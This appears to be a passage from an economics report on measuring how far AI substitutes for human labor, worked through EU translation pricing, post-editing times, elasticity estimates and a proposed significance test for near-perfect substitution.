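For each group, the tracker needs the number of units buyers ordered from people and from AI, the prices they paid, and the human time spent on each unit. Human time includes checking or fixing AI output, and the price of AI includes the cost of failed attempts.

List prices can be misleading because a translator's official rate can stay the same for years while the discounts agencies take off it grow. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. In Belgium, agencies took discounts off the word rate in 72% of the cases translators described, typically for passages that resemble earlier translations.

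Human work needs checking too, so a fair comparison includes the cost of checking for both AI and humans. In 2026, the Translation Centre expects to pay outside contractors €5.9 million for translations and plans to spend €6.6 million, including a share of its overheads, on checking their work.

In every round, blind graders can compare the quality of a sample of human and AI work. The texts should be new each time, because AI developers may have trained their models on the old ones. Trials and prices are worth updating quarterly, since a leading model can lose half of its market share within twelve weeks. Wage data are rarely good enough to justify more than one estimate a year. If a task has to change, researchers can run the old and new versions side by side for one round and link the two series.

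### A worked task: documents for publication

The Translation Centre sells human and machine translation separately, as well as post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*, a trade-press article, gives the number of pages the Centre expects from a freelancer in a day. The last column of the table assumes an eight-hour day.

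| Service | Intended result | Price per page | Pages per day, up to | Human minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Text fit for publication | €91.50 | 10 | 48 |
| Full post-editing | Text comparable to a human translation | €86.00 | 15 | 32 |
| Light post-editing | General understanding, not publication | €51.50 | 20 | 24 |
| Automatic translation | Uncorrected machine output | €0.30 | | 0 |

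Going by the first and last rows, a translator costs 305 times as much as AI. But an agency that wants to publish a document can't use the uncorrected text, so the task has to be defined as producing a page fit for publication, which only the first two services do.

A page takes 48 minutes by hand and 32 minutes with a machine draft, including corrections, so the rate of exchange is 16 minutes of human work per page of machine output. These times are based on page counts expected in a tender, not on measurements, so a real tracker would time the work.

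Replacing an hour of a translator's work takes 3.75 pages of machine output, which cost €1.13. Belgian agencies that pay translators by the hour pay about €35 on average, though only five people in Girletti and Lefer's survey reported such a rate. The cost of machine output relative to human labor is therefore about 0.03, the low end of the 0.03 to 0.30 range that Stevens's spending data imply for freelance work.

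At that price, machine drafts are worth using wherever they save time, but they can save only a third of it. Buying a second machine draft of the same page replaces almost no additional human labor.

The price of human work gives a less consistent picture:

| Measure | Translation | Full post-editing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation Centre's price per page | €91.50 | €86.00 | −6% |
| Expected human time per page | 48 minutes | 32 minutes | −33% |
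| Belgian agencies' average rate per word, English to French | €0.09 | €0.05 | −44% |

The word rates come from 12 translators for each service in Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), and they don't distinguish full from light post-editing. A translator who is paid €0.05 a word for post-editing instead of €0.09 for translation, and works 1.5 times as fast, earns 17% less per hour. Earning the same would require working 1.8 times as fast. So either post-editing saves more time than the Centre expects, or agencies pay less per hour for it. The survey's hourly rates suggest that post-editing does pay less, but the samples are tiny, with €25 for post-editing (two people) and about €32 for translation (four people).

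The Translation Centre's prices differ so little partly because it doesn't set them to make a profit. It aims to break even on language services, give or take €1 million, according to its *Draft Single Programming Document 2027-2029* (2026). Its prices help define the task but are weak evidence of what a competitive market would charge.

*Elasticity of substitution.* Because uncorrected machine output is almost free, a further price cut would hardly change what buyers do. Their real choice is between human translation and post-editing, so that is the pair whose elasticity can be measured. The Translation Centre reports that post-edited pages were 9% of the total in 2021, and its target for 2027 is 70%. If both services had cost the same in 2021 and post-editing is now 6% cheaper, the usual calculation gives

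log[(70/30)/(9/91)] / log(91.50/86.00) = 51

This estimate of near-perfect substitution is unusable because the equal prices in 2021 are an assumption and the 70% is a target. Machine translation also improved in those years, and the Centre's policy was to promote post-editing.

A random discount would give a better estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Centre took 10% off the price of post-editing for randomly chosen clients. Clients who pay the full €86.00 choose post-editing for 60 of every 100 pages, and those who pay €77.40 choose it for 72. The ratio of post-edited to human pages rises from 1.5 to 2.57, and the elasticity is log(2.57/1.5) / log(86.00/77.40), or about 5.

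This is the elasticity between two services that both contain human labor. The discount reduces the human time needed for 100 pages from 64 hours to about 61. Even if the two services were perfect substitutes and every client chose post-editing, those pages would still take 53 hours of human time, compared with 80 without machines. So the tracker has to measure the human minutes in a post-edited page as closely as it measures the elasticity.

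In the next round, better software might let a post-editor finish 20 pages a day at the same quality. A page of machine output would then replace 24 minutes of human work instead of 16, and the relative cost would fall from 0.03 to 0.02, but the elasticity might still be 5. A single "substitutability score" would not show which of these three measures had changed.

Existing studies of machine translation don't supply the missing elasticity. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translator employment was lower where people used Google Translate more, a result supported by an instrumental-variable estimate. This is evidence that machines replaced some translators, but Google Translate is free to use, so there is no price change to relate to the quantities.

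### Testing for near-perfect substitution

Researchers cannot prove that an elasticity is infinite, because a very large one would produce almost the same data. They can only show that it lies above some bound, which they should choose in advance. A bound of 50, or an inverse elasticity of 0.02, is sensible. In the simple CES economy with 1,000 units of AI per worker and no other capital, the wage is 41% higher at an elasticity of 20 than under perfect substitution, but only about 15% higher at 50.

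An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool. It starts from the assumption that the inverse elasticity is zero, so a small or careless study will usually fail to reject perfect substitution. The tracker should reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the inverse elasticity is at least 0.02 and giving up that assumption only if

estimate + 1.645 × standard error < 0.02

This is a one-sided test at the 95% level. A study that estimates exactly zero passes only if its standard error is below about 0.012. But even when substitution is perfect, half of all estimates will be above zero by chance, and a study with a standard error of 0.012 will then fail. The last column shows the precision needed for an 80% chance of passing.

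| Goal | Largest standard error if the estimate is zero | Largest standard error for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the elasticity is above 50 (one-sided test) | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Tell an elasticity of 20 from infinity (two-sided test) | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Few immigration studies are this precise. In the 2011 critique by Borjas, Grogger and Hanson, the estimate for all men with cell and year effects was −0.008, with a standard error of 0.013. Its upper limit is 0.013, below the 0.02 that corresponds to an elasticity of 50. The same regression for full-time men gives an upper limit of 0.024, which is slightly too high. Adding the fixed effects in the last row of their table raises the limit for all men to 0.047. The data therefore support an elasticity above 50 in one version of the regression, but not reliably.

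The test accounts only for random error in the estimate. Errors in measuring the quantities bias the inverse elasticity toward zero, so researchers have to correct for them first. Otherwise, a task that should fail the test may pass if the study is large enough.

A trial that varies the mix of AI and human work offers a more direct test. Suppose the ratio of AI to human work rises from 1:9 to 9:1. The rate of exchange between them falls by 58% if the elasticity is 5, by 20% if it is 20 and by 8% if it is 50. To pass the test, researchers would have to show that the rate falls by less than 8%. The trial must include hard cases, since a rate that is constant for easy pages may not be constant for hard ones.

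Discount experiments near this bound work best when the discounts are small. Suppose buyers initially split their orders evenly between AI and people. If AI becomes 10% cheaper, its share rises to 99.5% at an elasticity of 50 and to 100% under perfect substitution, which are nearly impossible to tell apart. With a 1% discount, the shares are 62% and 100%.

If a tracker runs many tests, some tasks will also pass by luck. With 100 tasks and four rounds a year, up to 20 of the 400 tests could wrongly pass if every task were exactly at the bound. Requiring a task to pass twice in a row, with new data each time, would reduce the number of wrong passes to about one a year.

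### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in whether they record AI's price and quantity. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it measures | Data it needs | Who holds them | Delay | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and hours by skill group | Inverse elasticity, as a partial effect | Hours and wages, plus AI work and its price in each group | Statistical agencies; nobody for the AI part | 1–3 years | Mistaking changes in demand for changes in supply |
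| AI supply shocks, such as bans or staggered launches | Effect of a sudden change in available AI | Dates and places of the change; pay and employment | AI suppliers, payroll firms, platforms | Months, once a shock occurs | Using a comparison group that the shock also affects |
| AI spending and prices | Elasticity of substitution | AI bills, wage bills, price per unit of finished work | Employers, payment companies, AI suppliers | 1–3 months | Mistaking better AI for a response to lower prices |
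| Exposure scores and payrolls | Relative change in employment | Task ratings and payroll records | Payroll firms, statistical agencies | 1–12 months | Blaming AI for other changes in the same occupations |
| Freelance platforms | Change in orders and pay for each type of work | Job posts, bids, contracts | Platforms | Days to weeks | Missing work that leaves the platform or changes in type |
| Trials with AI alone and people alone | Rate of exchange at one point | Sample tasks, human time, blind grading | Researchers | Weeks | Using tasks that are easier to hand over than real work |
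| Trials that vary the mix | Rate of exchange at several mixes; elasticity | The same, with random AI budgets | Nobody yet | Months | Too few cases; applies to one task and one model |
| Public price lists and contracts | Relative price at a stated quality | Prices, pages and definitions of each service | Public buyers | About a year | Mistaking official prices for market prices |

Trials and spending records are the best pair for a first version. The trials supply the rate of exchange and the quality adjustment, and the spending records show whether buyers act on them. Payroll data can then show what happens to workers, but they shouldn't be the basis for an elasticity.

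### Signs that should appear together

As AI approaches perfect substitution on some task, several things should happen at about the same time:

- The price of human work follows the price of finished AI work. If a page that needs no human correction falls from €50 to €40, translators who charged €50 have to accept about €40 as well.
- The price of human work stops responding to the mix. If a tenth of all translators retire, the pay of the others rises by about 2% relative to the AI price at an elasticity of 5, but by only 0.2% at 50.
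- The rate of exchange stays the same as AI takes over more of the work, including the difficult cases.
- Individual buyers switch completely when the price difference is small, instead of dividing their orders.
- Buyers check AI work no more than they check human work.

Any one of these signs can have another cause. Prices for human work also fall in a recession, and a buyer may switch completely because its software supports only one method. All five together would be much harder to explain without near-perfect substitution.

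The fifth sign is clearly absent in translation. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90% to 98% of people and companies using machine translation or language models still do some post-editing. The evidence on prices is mixed. Girletti and Lefer report that the European Language Industry Survey recorded its first overall decline in freelancers' prices in 2024. But in another survey that year, about 70% of respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

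### False alarms

AI can do an enormous amount of work without replacing many people. The European Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, produced 763.5 million pages in 2024, according to the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025). At 10 pages a day, that is a year's work for about 350,000 translators. The Commission's translation department has a staff of 1,944, so hardly any of these pages can have replaced a human translation. People mostly used the service for texts they would otherwise have left untranslated.

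New buyers can have the same effect on a smaller scale. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were new to buying commercial translation. Their *Open Call for Tender for translation services* (2025) required at least automatic translation and made human correction optional. Such an order adds to AI's share of the market and may even create work for post-editors.

Average prices can fall because the mix of orders has changed, even if AI hasn't pushed prices down. The Translation Centre's forecast revenue per page dropped from about €67 in its 2025 budget to €58 in its 2026 budget, but the Commission had also nearly doubled its planned spending at the Centre. Most of that was for 240,000 pages of a single service, and the Commission's orders average only about €29 a page.

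Finally, employers can use AI as a reason to pay less for the same work. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that repairing a machine translation can take more work than translating the text from scratch. If an agency renames a job "post-editing" and cuts the rate by 40% while the translator works just as many hours, the machine has replaced no labor. Researchers need records of working time to distinguish this kind of pay cut from substitution.

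### Missed alarms

Jobs can disappear without layoffs, and a tracker that counts only dismissals would miss those losses. The Translation Centre had 233 authorized posts in 2009 and 193 in 2025. In recent years it has saved money by not replacing people who retired, partly to prepare for new technology.

Work can also disappear from the records. A company that switches to a free translation program stops appearing among an agency's clients. As on freelance platforms, the remaining orders may be the better-paid ones, so average prices can rise while the market shrinks. A tracker therefore has to follow a fixed set of buyers, including those that stop buying.

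Combining different buyers can also hide perfect substitution. Suppose post-editing and human translation are perfect substitutes for every buyer, but some switch when post-editing is 5% cheaper and others only at 10%, 20% or 30%, because mistakes cost them more. As the price of post-editing falls, each buyer switches all at once, but the market shifts gradually, and the estimated elasticity might be 5. Records of individual buyers' orders would show the abrupt switches.

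The elasticity can also miss a sudden change that the relative cost would have predicted. While AI is still slightly too expensive for anyone to buy, there is no AI spending to analyze, but repeated trials would show the relative cost falling toward the threshold at which people would start buying. This makes the relative cost the most useful early warning for tasks that people still do entirely without AI.

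### Records to open or collect

Public buyers could fill some of the gaps at little cost. The Translation Centre publishes its prices by service and its expected pages by client, but its budget doesn't show how many pages of each service each client buys. That breakdown would let researchers compare human translation with post-editing across about 60 clients. Data by language pair would help too. Slator's *Trad 23 Translation Contract* reports that a large European Commission contract has 50 lots, each with its own language pair and estimated yearly pages. However, some contracts in the Translation Centre's *Procurement Plan 2026* (2025) combine translation and revision with post-editing, so buyers would have to record the price of each service separately.

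Private companies hold most of the rest:

- *AI suppliers* know how much customers use and what they pay after discounts. A tracker would need totals for each task and industry.
- *Employers and agencies* know who did the work. They would need to log human minutes on each job, separating new work from checking and repair, and keep a record of rejected output.
- *Payment companies* such as Ramp could link their spending records to payrolls, which would add each firm's own employees.
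- *Freelance platforms* have job posts that nobody filled. They could ask clients whether AI did the work instead.

Few of these companies would publish this data, because prices and clients are trade secrets. A statistical agency could link the records in a secure facility and release only averages, much as Statistics Denmark linked records for the chatbot survey.

Company files don't show whether AI replaced human work or met new demand, so someone has to ask buyers what they would have done without AI. Existing surveys could add this question, along with separate questions about translation and post-editing. The European Language Industry Survey doesn't distinguish the two, and 40% of the language professionals who answered in 2025 came from three countries, according to Girletti and Lefer. The random discounts and the trials with varied mixes would also have to be set up. Without them,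 a tracker could report the rate of exchange and the relative cost, but its elasticity estimate would depend on assumptions about what else had changed.
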